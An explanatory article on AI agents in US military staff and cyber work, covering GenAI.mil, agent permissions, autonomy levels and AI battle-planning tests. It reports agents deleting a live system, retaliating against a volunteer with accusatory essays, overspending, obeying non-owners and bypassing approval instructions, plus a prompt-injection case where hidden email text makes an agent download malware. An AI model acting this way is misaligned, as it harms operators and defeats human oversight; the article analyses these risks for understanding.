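# AI agents in military staff work and cyber operations, 2025–2026

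## What an AI agent is and what it can touch on a military network

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a task over several steps, choosing and using software tools. During 2025 and 2026, the US Department of Defense (which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) and several allied militaries began adding agents to the AI assistants their people already used. An assistant answers questions or drafts text on request, but changes nothing itself. How much more an agent can do depends on its tools and permissions. Its tools are the programs and data connections it can call, such as a database query or a firewall command. Its permissions are what its account can technically read, write or run. Staff work and cyber operations are natural places to try agents because most of the work in both already happens on a computer.

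### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent of it, engineers wrap the model in an ordinary program, the orchestration layer, which runs a loop:

1. A person gives a goal in plain language. The program passes the goal to the model, along with a list of the available tools.
2. The model writes a request to use one of them, for example a query for every truck in a battalion that is awaiting repair.
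3. The program runs that query under some account's permissions and adds the result to the text in front of the model.
4. The model writes either another request or a final answer. The loop goes on until an answer comes, the program reaches a limit on steps or time, or a person stops it.

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes the same cycle in a military setting and adds that such agents keep a memory of past steps and can break a long job into smaller ones. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a planned project on software that keeps fetching context and may then act on it. The project excludes systems that only look up documents and answer from them.

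Only step 3 can affect the outside world. It runs in conventional software, where a permission check can block a request regardless of what the model has written.

Step 3 also has a weakness, because the tool's result reaches the model as text, just as the user's instructions did. A document or email that the agent opens can therefore contain instructions to the model, which security specialists call prompt injection. Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give an example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), in which hidden text in a phishing email gets a mailbox-monitoring agent to download malware. By contrast, an assistant that reads the same email might write a bad summary.

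A routine job shows the difference between an assistant and an agent. A battalion might owe its headquarters a monthly readiness report on how many soldiers are fit to deploy, how many trucks run, and who has finished which training. An assistant has no connection to the systems involved, so a staff officer exports a list from the maintenance system and another from the personnel system, pastes both into a chat window and asks for a summary. The officer sees that one company's truck figures are a month old, phones the company, corrects the draft, types the numbers into the reporting system and submits them.

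With an agent, the officer types one sentence. The agent queries both databases, finds that one company's entry is out of date, searches a shared drive for a newer spreadsheet, calculates the percentages and fills in the form. It then either leaves the form for the officer or submits it, depending on its configuration.

The agent probably saves most of a morning. But the officer who pulled the figures by hand also looked them over, and that check is lost unless someone restores it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents with tools may still rely on the model's internal knowledge, often without any sign of it in the output. If a submitted report contains a plausible but invented truck count, headquarters will plan with that number.

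### What staffs and cyber units do

A military staff helps a commander make decisions. Its members gather information about the enemy, the ground and their own forces, and use it to estimate such things as where the enemy will probably go and whether the fuel will last. They plan, usually by working out several courses of action, each a complete way to carry out the mission. Once the commander has chosen one, they write the orders and track how they are carried out. Much of this work is reading and writing, and early work normally passes through several people who could catch an error before it reaches troops. There is less chance to catch an error at the end of the process, because orders and tracking systems move people and supplies.

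Cyber units operate, defend and attack networks. Operating a network means keeping its accounts, servers and links running. Defending it means looking for intruders and removing them, and attacking means breaking into an adversary's systems to spy on or disrupt them. Most networks that US units operate and defend are part of the Department of Defense Information Network (DODIN), the collective name for the US military's computer networks worldwide. In this work, advice is very close to action, because a recommendation to block an address can be the same line of text as the command that blocks it.

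Some of the software in use so far is only advisory. The U.S. Army says Army Cyber Command added a conversational interface, GuardianGPT, and a workflow engine, NimbusAI, to the platform that holds its defensive network data. Soldiers ask questions in ordinary language and get briefings back, but according to the Army, a soldier still decides how to intercept a threat. In August 2026, however, Adm. Frank Bradley, who heads U.S. Special Operations Command, spoke of working toward systems that "can auto defend" (Breaking Defense, *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’*, 2026).

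### Networks, authorizations and accounts

The department separates its networks by classification level. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic, SIPRNet carries material up to Secret, and Top Secret work has its own networks. An agent on NIPRNet cannot directly query a database on SIPRNet, so the network it runs on is the first limit on what it can access.

Many commercial models run in their vendors' cloud data centers, so a second scale applies. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) evaluates cloud services for the department, and its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sorts them by the data they may hold. Impact Level 2 covers unclassified information that needs no special control. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as many personnel records, which law or policy restricts. Level 5 adds unclassified national security systems,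 and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret.

DISA grants the cloud company a provisional authorization, such as Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* at Level 5. Separately, a senior official in the relevant military organization accepts the risk of running a particular system by granting it an authorization to operate (ATO).

GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, opened on December 9, 2025 with Google's Gemini. The Department of War's announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), puts all the platform's tools at Level 5. That level describes how sensitive the data may be, not which records an agent may alter, so an agent that searches regulations and an agent that reassigns trucks can both run at Level 5. Level 5 data is unclassified but can still be important, since much personnel, maintenance and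 supply work is unclassified.

The Pentagon's use of agents started on unclassified networks. In Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, explains that most users are on those networks and that classified and top secret ones will come later. The same platform now has Agent Designer, which staff members use to build their own agents.

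Access within a network depends on accounts. The Department of War's *DoW ICAM Workflow Implementation Guide* (2026) replaces a paper request form with automated checks of a person's training, clearance and role. Routine requests need no human decision, while riskier ones go to an approver. Administrators must disable an account within 24 hours of being notified that its owner has left. The department counts "non-human identities" among the riskier kinds of access, along with administrator roles and bulk data export, but the guide sets no separate rules for AI agents.

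One way an agent can get its permissions is by working through its user's account, as Google's agents do when they act on a user's behalf. Unless someone restricts its access, the agent can then reach everything the user can, including systems the user never opens, and the logs may not show whether the user or the agent took a given action.

Alternatively, the organization can give the agent its own account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors prefer this approach, with separate cryptographic keys for each agent, an entry in a trusted registry and only the permissions the agent needs for its job. The risk then is that someone with few permissions can make requests to an agent that has many. In their example, an agent that installs software patches has write access across the whole file system. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and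 clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs.

The principle of least privilege, which means giving an account only the access it needs, is hard to apply when nobody knows in advance which tools a task will require. Booth and colleagues list this as an open question. Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, told the conference covered by Breaking Defense that practice has moved from least access toward giving an agent everything it needs to operate independently. He added that the government has no unified identity system for agents across agencies. Pilots of new identity tools were due to begin in the fall of 2026.

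### Five levels of access

Researchers have graded automation for decades, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea work. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels named for the user's role, from operator (the user directs everything) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (the user can only watch). They treat an agent's autonomy as separate from its tools, so an agent that runs unsupervised all day with only a calculator is highly autonomous but can do very little, while one that has many tools but checks with its user before each step can do a lot with little autonomy.

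On a military network both things matter, so the levels below combine what an agent can change with what a person must do first.

| Level | What the agent can do | With the readiness report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads | Queries data and answers questions | Looks up how many trucks run |
| 2. Drafts | Prepares a document, plan or command that a person must put to use | Fills in the form; the officer submits it |
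| 3. Acts after approval | Carries out an action once a person approves it (human in the loop) | Submits when the officer clicks "approve" |
| 4. Acts unless stopped | Acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it (human on the loop) | Submits at 6 p.m. unless the officer cancels |
| 5. Acts alone | Acts with nobody placed to stop it in time | Submits; the officer may read the log later |

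Operational access, the ability to change a military system, record or operation without a further human act, begins at level 4. How reliably a level 3 agent is kept from such access depends on how it is built. In one design, the agent's account cannot submit anything until the officer clicks to approve it. In another, the account can submit at any time, but a written instruction tells the model to ask first. Both designs nominally have a human in the loop, but the second relies entirely on the model following that instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents may bypass such instructions in pursuit of their objectives, and advise that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

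Each action an agent takes has its own autonomy level, so one agent can operate at several levels. It might read personnel files at level 1, write emails at level 2 and submit reports at level 3. An official's assurance that an agent has a human in the loop is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which actions it covers. Most agents fall short of full autonomy (level 5), according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and autonomy scales.

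### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memo that set out to make the department an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). The strategy centers on seven "pace-setting projects". Each project has a single leader, and its progress is shown to senior officials every month. The units due to take over each project were to give its first demonstration within six months.

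| Project | Area | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Agents for battle management and decision support |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster AI-enabled simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Technical intelligence turned into weapons in hours instead of years |
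| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterrence through "dynamic pressure", a phrase the memo leaves unexplained |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Commercial models for three million personnel, at all classification levels |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | A "playbook" for building and deploying agents in office work |

Two of the seven concern agents by name. Enterprise Agents covers administration. Agent Network has a far wider scope, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", the kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Beyond those two entries Hegseth wrote almost nothing specific to agents. The memo contains no definition of one, no list of actions that need a person's approval and no limit on permissions. (It has a classified annex, which may go further.)

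The rest of the memo has more effect on what agents can touch, mostly by loosening limits. Hegseth authorized the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs much of the effort, to direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses one of the office's data requests must justify the refusal within seven days. Officials must also remove "blockers" in areas including ATOs, testing and certification, and a new monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. The newest commercial models are to be available within 30 days of their public release. An agent could therefore keep its account and permissions while its underlying model changes several times a year, and each change may alter how the agent uses that access.

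Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not quite do what their operators intend. Other strategies followed, including a national cyber strategy in March 2026 and a Navy strategy. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy strategy repeats this argument and calls for shipboard agents that keep working when communications fail.

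The National Security Agency, itself part of the department, was one of the six agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance, which gives quite different advice. It recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and warns against ever giving them broad or unrestricted access. Kill chain execution does not seem to fit that description. Project leaders still have an obvious reason to follow Hegseth's memo, because it is an order rather than advice and he had told the Chief Digital and AI Office to measure the projects on how fast they deploy.

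## GenAI.mil: agents built by staff members

Of Hegseth's seven projects, GenAI.mil is the one most personnel are likely to have used. It opened in December 2025 as a chat assistant. Three months later it added Agent Designer, which lets any user build an agent without writing code. By November 2026, users had built more than half a million agents. Officials describe these agents mostly as reading documents and writing drafts, which is level 1 or 2 on the scale above. Google's commercial version of the same software can also send messages and change records, so the limit seems to come from how administrators have set up GenAI.mil.

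### From chat to Agent Designer

The December version let people chat with Gemini, get answers from documents they uploaded, and ground its answers in Google Search. Until then, about 80,000 people in the department had used commercial AI tools, according to figures from Emil Michael in Rogelberg's *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (2026). Hegseth wanted everyone else to start at once, and wrote to the workforce, "I expect every member of the department to log in, learn it" (quoted in Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The rollout was hasty, and Fortune (2026) relays reports that some workers had not heard of it on launch day.

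Agent Designer followed on March 10, 2026. The user describes a job in ordinary language and the software turns the description into an agent. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), a briefing for the department's technical staff, shows two ways to do this. The user can answer a series of questions from the Designer, or fill in the settings directly for more control. An agent may be little more than a name, a short description, a page of standing instructions and a choice of Gemini model. More elaborate designs have a coordinating agent that hands parts of the job to sub-agents.

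Suppose a training officer has to write an after-action report, the standard record of lessons learned, after every exercise. The officer could build an agent by describing the unit's format, uploading the regulation and a few good past reports, and telling the agent to ask for missing dates before it drafts anything. The officer could then paste in rough notes after each exercise and get back a draft in the right format.

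Builders can share their agents with their teams "for immediate deployment", according to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*. The announcement doesn't mention any review between building an agent and sharing it. If a training officer misreads a regulation when building an agent, everyone who uses it will probably repeat the mistake.

Training might catch some of this. Kelly (2026) says in *Gemini for Government* that Google and the Chief Digital and AI Office jointly run regular sessions and office hours. According to Olness, all users must complete training on rules of behavior, data security and spotting fabricated model output, and further modules cover Agent Designer. Neither gives the number of people trained, so it is unclear how many of the agents' builders had any training in building them.

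### How much people use the agents

Cameron Stanley, the Chief Digital and AI Officer, had expected users to build a handful of agents. They built over 40,000 in the first week, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page that Google sponsored. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* has the most detailed figures, which an unnamed official provided in mid-April. By then, users had built over 103,000 agents and run more than 1.1 million sessions, with about 180,000 sessions a week. A session is one use of one agent by one user.

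The 103,000 agents had 1.1 million sessions over roughly five weeks, an average of about 11 each. The typical agent must have had fewer, since a popular one can have thousands of sessions in a week. If, say, a hundred popular agents had 5,000 sessions each, the rest would average under six. Many were probably experiments that someone tried a few times and dropped.

The 1.1 million sessions over five weeks average about 220,000 a week, more than the 180,000 the official gave as the current rate. Weekly use had apparently fallen a little from an early peak while the number of agents kept growing. The platform had about 1.3 million users at the time, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), or one agent session a week for every seven users, so most people were still only chatting.

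The number of agents has grown a lot since then. CDAO (2026), the Chief Digital and AI Office's own announcement in June, put it in the "hundreds of thousands", and the Google-sponsored page put it above half a million by November. Neither source gave an up-to-date count of sessions, so the totals show that people kept building agents but not whether they kept using them. CDO Magazine (2026) reported 870,000 sessions in May, but that is lower than the April figure, presumably because it reflects an older snapshot or a different way of counting.

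User counts also conflict. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reported that James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said on September 22 that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million did so nearly every day. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure in its title. A platform can't have more users in one week than it has had in total, so either Mazol's figure was out of date or the two figures measure different things.

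Even the higher number is weak evidence of how useful the platform is, because the secretary had ordered everyone to use the tools. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in the research directorate, said that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil and that staff were "pressurized to use it", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. By contrast, Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, told Nextgov that the growth was "organic", because the department offers the tools without prescribing how people use them.

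### What people use them for

The official told Breaking Defense that some of the most popular agents do standard staff work, such as drafting after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. Others describe images in writing or analyze financial data and strategy documents. Google suggests simpler uses, such as preparing papers to read before a meeting, listing action items after a call, and writing nominations for employee awards.

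The best-known success is a report to Congress. Glassman told a short-staffed team with a report due to do its best with GenAI.mil. About a week later, the team called the result the best report it had written in five years. Glassman did not name the report. Michael has said that a congressional report that would have taken 200 hours of staff time now takes five.

If that is typical, the savings are large, because the department owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. But the praise for the anonymous report came from the people who produced it and was relayed by an official promoting the platform, and Michael did not say how long anyone spent checking the draft. Rogelberg concludes that quality is still an open question. Glassman doubts that there will be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains and compares the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced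 typewriters with Microsoft Word.

Both stories also concern the platform in general. Loading papers into a chat window and asking for a draft doesn't require an agent. Neither do Nextgov's examples, such as that of a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency who cut the drafting of statements of work "from weeks to hours". Officials' reports are therefore evidence that AI drafting saves time, but only weak evidence that agents do.

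The department needed those savings. Glassman said that it had lost "some really, really good people" through its deferred resignation program, while the war with Iran added work. Offices that are short of staff and have more work benefit most from having a tool write first drafts, but they also have the fewest people available to review those drafts closely.

### What the agents can read and change

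GenAI.mil agents can read documents that users upload. Since late June the platform has also offered the search functions of GAMECHANGER, a tool that holds more than 50,000 defense policy documents.

It is less clear whether these agents can query live records. The War Data Platform, formerly called Advana, gathers the department's logistics, finance, personnel and readiness data. In an August 2026 briefing, Olness describes the platform's link to GenAI.mil as "happening now" on the unclassified network and says custom agents can query live datasets through it. But Olness labels the briefing's most impressive examples "visionary". In one, an agent checks a contractor's proposal against a military testing standard, looks up the failure rate of the contractor's parts, and combines the two in a risk report. In another, which Olness presents as a future goal, AI monitors failure data and automatically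 triggers a review of a standard.

The details also call for caution because Olness used an AI tool in creating the briefing, and a backup slide reproduces the initial prompt. Some connection to live data probably exists, but the procurement agent and the self-triggering review are proposals.

According to the briefing, the AI inherits the user's own access to the War Data Platform, so it cannot fetch a dataset that the user is not allowed to see. Users may not give it classified data, personal identifying information or health information. Olness also warns that combining several unclassified datasets can produce classified information. Using only permitted queries, an engineer could cross-reference a parts standard with deployment data, both unclassified, and produce a sensitive account of which units have which weaknesses.

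The examples above involve only reading data. The closest evidence on whether agents can also write to other systems is Google's documentation of its commercial product, Gemini Enterprise. According to Google Cloud, Agent Designer in that product connects to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and the task tracker Jira, and can run agents on a recurring schedule. Google Cloud's *Use connector actions* describes steps that send messages, upload files and manage records. A scheduled agent with such a step would have full operational access, since it could change a record with nobody present.

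But ordinary users cannot grant these powers, because an agent gets only the connections, tools and permissions that an administrator has supplied, according to Google Cloud's *Workflow Builder overview*. Neither the department nor Google has announced write connections for GenAI.mil. Kliger described a platform that "can run tasks on its own", though a task can be as harmless as summarizing twenty files. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense stressed that agents produce drafts, which a person is supposed to review before submitting.

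The agents in use therefore appear to stop at level 2. If an agent cannot submit a staff estimate, a person has to do it. This is a technical barrier against unattended action, but it does not ensure that the person reads the estimate before submitting it.

### ChatGPT, Grok and the classified networks

On August 31, 2026, the department added ChatGPT Mil from OpenAI and Grok for Government from Starshield AI. Both run at Impact Level 5, like Gemini. ChatGPT Mil centers on chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a user has set up for a particular job. Staff can use it for repeatable work such as filling out travel forms, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Grok offers "reusable playbooks" for a similar purpose. OpenAI's intended uses include summarizing policy, reviewing contracts and generating internal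 reports, which all fit the drafting pattern. The department has said more ChatGPT features will follow but has not said which.

An official told Vincent that having several vendors prevents the department from becoming locked in to one. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was to have been one of the vendors. It insisted on contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the department demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge ruled the designation illegal in late August.

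Mazol said the planned expansion to classified networks will also include special access programs, which restrict information even further. A shortage of computing capacity may slow the expansion. Stanley told the same conference that AI "is getting put into everything" and that this "scares me", because neither the department nor industry has enough computing power. Agents make the shortage worse because one task can require many calls to the model, while a chat question requires one. The department had given the tool to three million people six months earlier, and Stanley said it was now looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents.

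### Deleted systems and the case for speed

Critics of fast adoption point to what commercial agents have done when they had permission to act. In one case recounted by Breaking Defense, Kiro, an agent from Amazon's cloud business, reportedly tried to upgrade a piece of software by deleting it and starting over. It didn't need anyone's approval, and the outage lasted 13 hours. After a volunteer maintaining a public Python resource rejected another agent's proposed change, the agent published essays accusing the volunteer of prejudice against AIs. A third agent, which ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes".

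The Kiro case matters most for the military. Breaking Defense reports that the agent was doing a legitimate job, had an account that could delete, and could change the live system without anyone approving its plan. By that account, nobody broke in and nothing malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. A GenAI.mil agent that only drafts cannot cause that kind of outage unless administrators give it similar permissions.

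Pentagon officials respond that they have safeguards. Robert Malpass, the deputy chief digital and AI officer for intelligence, points to a test and evaluation team that has been working out how to judge whether AI workflows are safe and reliable. The unnamed official cited the Impact Level 5 authorization as proof of "rigorous security controls". That answer is weaker because the level does not limit what an agent may delete.

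The officials mainly cite competition with rivals. Andrew Mapes, the acting principal deputy in the same office, called AI a race in which the military cannot take five to ten years to bring in something new. "I'm on team 'Go Fast,'" Malpass added. Graham reports that in September the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach."

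This is a decent argument for giving staff good models quickly, and a ten-year procurement cycle would be absurd for software that changes every few months. But it doesn't settle much about what agents should be permitted to do. The department could give every office the newest drafting agent within weeks and still take its time deciding which agents may write to a supply database. It seems to have done roughly this on GenAI.mil so far.

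### WarClaw

A startup called Edgerunner AI argues that the large commercial models are the problem. Its agent, WarClaw, came out in 2026 and does much the same office work, including searching databases, interpreting intelligence reports, drafting briefings and connecting to programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. But according to Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war*, Edgerunner trains smaller models on selected military data with the help of former operators, and the models can run on local machines with no internet connection. A submarine could use such an agent when it could not reach Google's data centers.

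Tyler Xuan Saltsman, the founder, says the models cannot choose their own strategy for a task without the operator's permission, and that their operation can be audited. The company has contracts or research agreements with Special Operations Command and the Army's special warfare school. It is also working with the Navy to put the software on submarines and warships, and with Lockheed Martin and the Army on a new command-and-control system.

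Defense One cites research in support of the company's case. When scientists from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere ran agents built on Claude and on the Chinese model Kimi, the agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on the systems they ran on. A paper that Saltsman co-wrote found that agents based on the best-known models rejected military commands about 98 percent of the time.

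Saltsman sells the alternative, and the two findings call for different remedies. Training on military data may well make a model refuse fewer orders, but it is not clear that it would make the model delete fewer files. A model that complies more readily arguably needs firmer permission checks. WarClaw's more relevant protection is its requirement for an operator's consent, which an engineer could also build around Gemini. As with any level 3 agent, the strength of that protection depends on whether the software enforces it.

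### The classification pilot

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI in deciding what information is secret, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Within six months, the department is to begin a small deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a suite of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions, which first determine whether information needs protection and at what level. Until now, specially designated officials have made these decisions.

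The existing process is slow and unreliable. An August notice to industry cited outdated guidance, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabeling and help allies get information they need. But Wallin worries that the same system could make mistakes faster, so that sensitive material is released before anyone notices. An adversary could also piece together a secret from many releases that are harmless separately, which is the problem Olness raises about combining datasets.

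The department did not immediately say which models the pilot will use. The memo's reported wording also does not make clear what a human official will still have to do. If an official signs each decision, ACME is a drafting tool. If its label takes effect unless someone objects, ACME has operational access. That access would be far-reaching, because classification determines which network a document may sit on and therefore which people and other agents can read it.

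## COA-GPT and other tests of AI-written battle plans

The staff estimates that people draft on GenAI.mil eventually feed into battle plans. Several military programs are meant to have AI write more of the plan itself, and researchers have been testing how well it can. The tools are very fast, and in some tests their courses of action scored about as well as a person's, or better. They look weaker at the earlier step of working out what the problem is. The scores are hard to compare because each test used its own definition of a good plan, and some definitions were crude.

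### From mission to order

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, divide military planning into mission analysis, course-of-action development, analysis and decision. A written order follows. Suppose a brigade has to seize a town on the far side of a river:

1. **Mission analysis.** The staff reads the order from above, the intelligence reports and the list of available forces. It then states the problem: what the brigade must do, what it may not do, what it is assuming and what the commander still needs to find out.
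2. **Courses of action.** The staff works out several ways to take the town, such as crossing at the north bridge or crossing at two places at once.
3. **Wargame.** Officers play each option against the enemy's likely reactions, on a map or in a simulator, and note where it breaks down.
4. **Decision.** The commander picks an option, often with changes.
5. **Order.** The staff turns the choice into tasks, times and boundaries for each unit.

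Mistakes in the first step carry through to the rest. If nobody notices that the north bridge can't hold a tank, every option may depend on it, and a wargame that models the bridge as sound won't reveal the problem. Park and colleagues similarly argue that a plan built on a wrong forecast of the enemy's actions may fail however well the staff wrote it. They propose uses for AI at every stage but note that secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature the existing systems are.

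### COA-GPT

COA-GPT, a research testbed at the Army Research Laboratory, covers mainly the second step and some of the third. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes the original version. A person supplied the mission, a terrain description and a list of every unit with its position. The program added a few lines of Army doctrine and sent it all to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which returned a named plan with one command for each friendly unit. The model could use only two commands: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. The person typed corrections, the model revised the plan, and after approval the program ran it in a simulation.

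The simulation was a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. A task force had to cross a river by four bridges, destroy the defenders and take an objective on the far side. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat and each friendly unit lost. Trading one friendly unit for one enemy unit therefore left the score unchanged, a valuation few commanders would accept.

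Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. With human feedback, the best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert. Even without feedback, the text-only version did better on average than earlier AI systems, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the human or the earlier systems did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit a single command at the start, while the others could give new commands during the battle.

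The result is less impressive than the 3.4 percent figure sounds. Most of the enemy force waited in fixed positions. The human feedback was also scripted, and it contained many of the tactical decisions. The second comment gave the model most of a plan by telling it to cover one bridge with only the scout unit and send everything else except the aircraft in two groups against the enemy artillery.

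In 2024, a person who wanted to send a unit to a bridge typed the bridge's coordinates. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) reports that in the current version, leaders at several levels of command can direct the agents by drawing on a shared map, through an interface developed with the company Hyssos Tech. An officer could presumably sketch an arrow along a ridge and a line that no unit may cross, instead of describing both in a paragraph that the model might misread. The shared map should also help the officers, since everyone can see what the others have asked for.

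The Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The laboratory says the software could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but it published no results from the exercise. It still calls COA-GPT experimental, and its next steps include studying which planning staff jobs will change. Neither account describes a connection through which the software could send an order to a real unit, so COA-GPT appears to belong at level 2, where software drafts plans and people decide what to do with them.

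### Air Force crews against machines

The Air Force compared people and machines more directly in its 2025 experiments, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) describes the second round, DASH 2, as a test of whether AI could help operators make faster, smarter decisions. According to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*, the machines produced recommendations in under 10 seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams.

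More options help only if they are good, and DASH 3 examined their quality. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the Air Force's own account of it. Seven teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force, brought tools that operators from the United States, Canada and Britain used in a simulated fight. The tools had to produce what the Air Force calls battle courses of action, which are narrower than a brigade's plan. One example is a bomber's choice among several approaches, each needing different refueling, reconnaissance and suppression of air defenses.

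| | Time to produce courses of action | Share that were "viable and tactically valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Human crews | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| AI tools | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best |

The gap is large, but the table compares the best machine result with typical human performance. Henley doesn't say how the other tools scored, how many plans were judged, who judged them or by what criteria. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so people introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. One operator, 1st Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. That is favorable, but hard to reconcile with 97 percent unless a plan could count as valid while still needing work.

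Col. John Ohlund, who led the effort, said the team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which experimental planning algorithms made subtle errors. Subtle errors are more worrying because a crew with one minute to choose will probably catch an absurd plan but could miss one that is slightly wrong. DASH 3 is decent evidence that software can produce usable options for a well-defined tactical problem much faster than people can, but it provides little evidence about how often those options would fail against a real enemy.

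### IFPV and the choice of opponent

Running a plan against an opponent that fights back is a good way to find its weak points. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from Zhengzhou University in China, did this with bombers and fighters attacking a command center behind layered air defenses. It divided the planning among three agents. One proposes routes, one estimates each route's chance of success, losses and time, and one assigns aircraft and sets the timing. A rule-based checker then looks for violations, such as a plan that uses more missiles than the aircraft carry, and sends errors back for repair.

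A plan succeeded if it destroyed the command center. Plans that a single model wrote in one step succeeded 72 percent of the time, and the full system's plans succeeded 86 percent of the time. The paper's headline figure of a 19.4 percent improvement is this 14-percentage-point increase relative to the single model's rate. Average losses also fell, from 2.28 aircraft to 1.33.

More agents did not always help. When Huang and colleagues removed the route-finding agent, the success rate dropped to 65 percent, below the single model's. Removing the agent that estimates outcomes left the success rate at 77 percent.

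All those figures come from runs against a fairly simple opponent. The team also built a tougher opponent around a small language model it had trained to predict where the aircraft would fly. The full system succeeded against it 61 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for plans by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of opponent could matter more than the choice of planner. In the harder of two scenarios, plans by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 65 percent of the time against the simple opponent, 53 percent against the trained one and 100 percent against one run by a general-purpose language model. A staff that tested the plans only against the last opponent would miss how often they failed against the other two.

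Huang and colleagues also had a language model and human experts rank seven plans on paper, then compared both rankings with the simulator's. The experts' order matched the simulator's except that they swapped the top two. The language model ranked fourth a plan that came sixth in simulation, with severe losses. So simulation catches bad plans that read well, although the experts caught most of them too.

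The simulator is very simple. The battlefield is two-dimensional, a run lasts at most 20 simulated seconds, and the attackers can't change their plan once it starts. The measure of success also leaves out civilians and whatever happens after the strike. IFPV shows that dividing up the work and checking it can improve a plan in a small, closed simulation, but it can't show that the same system would plan a real air campaign well.

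### MA-Bench and the step before the plan

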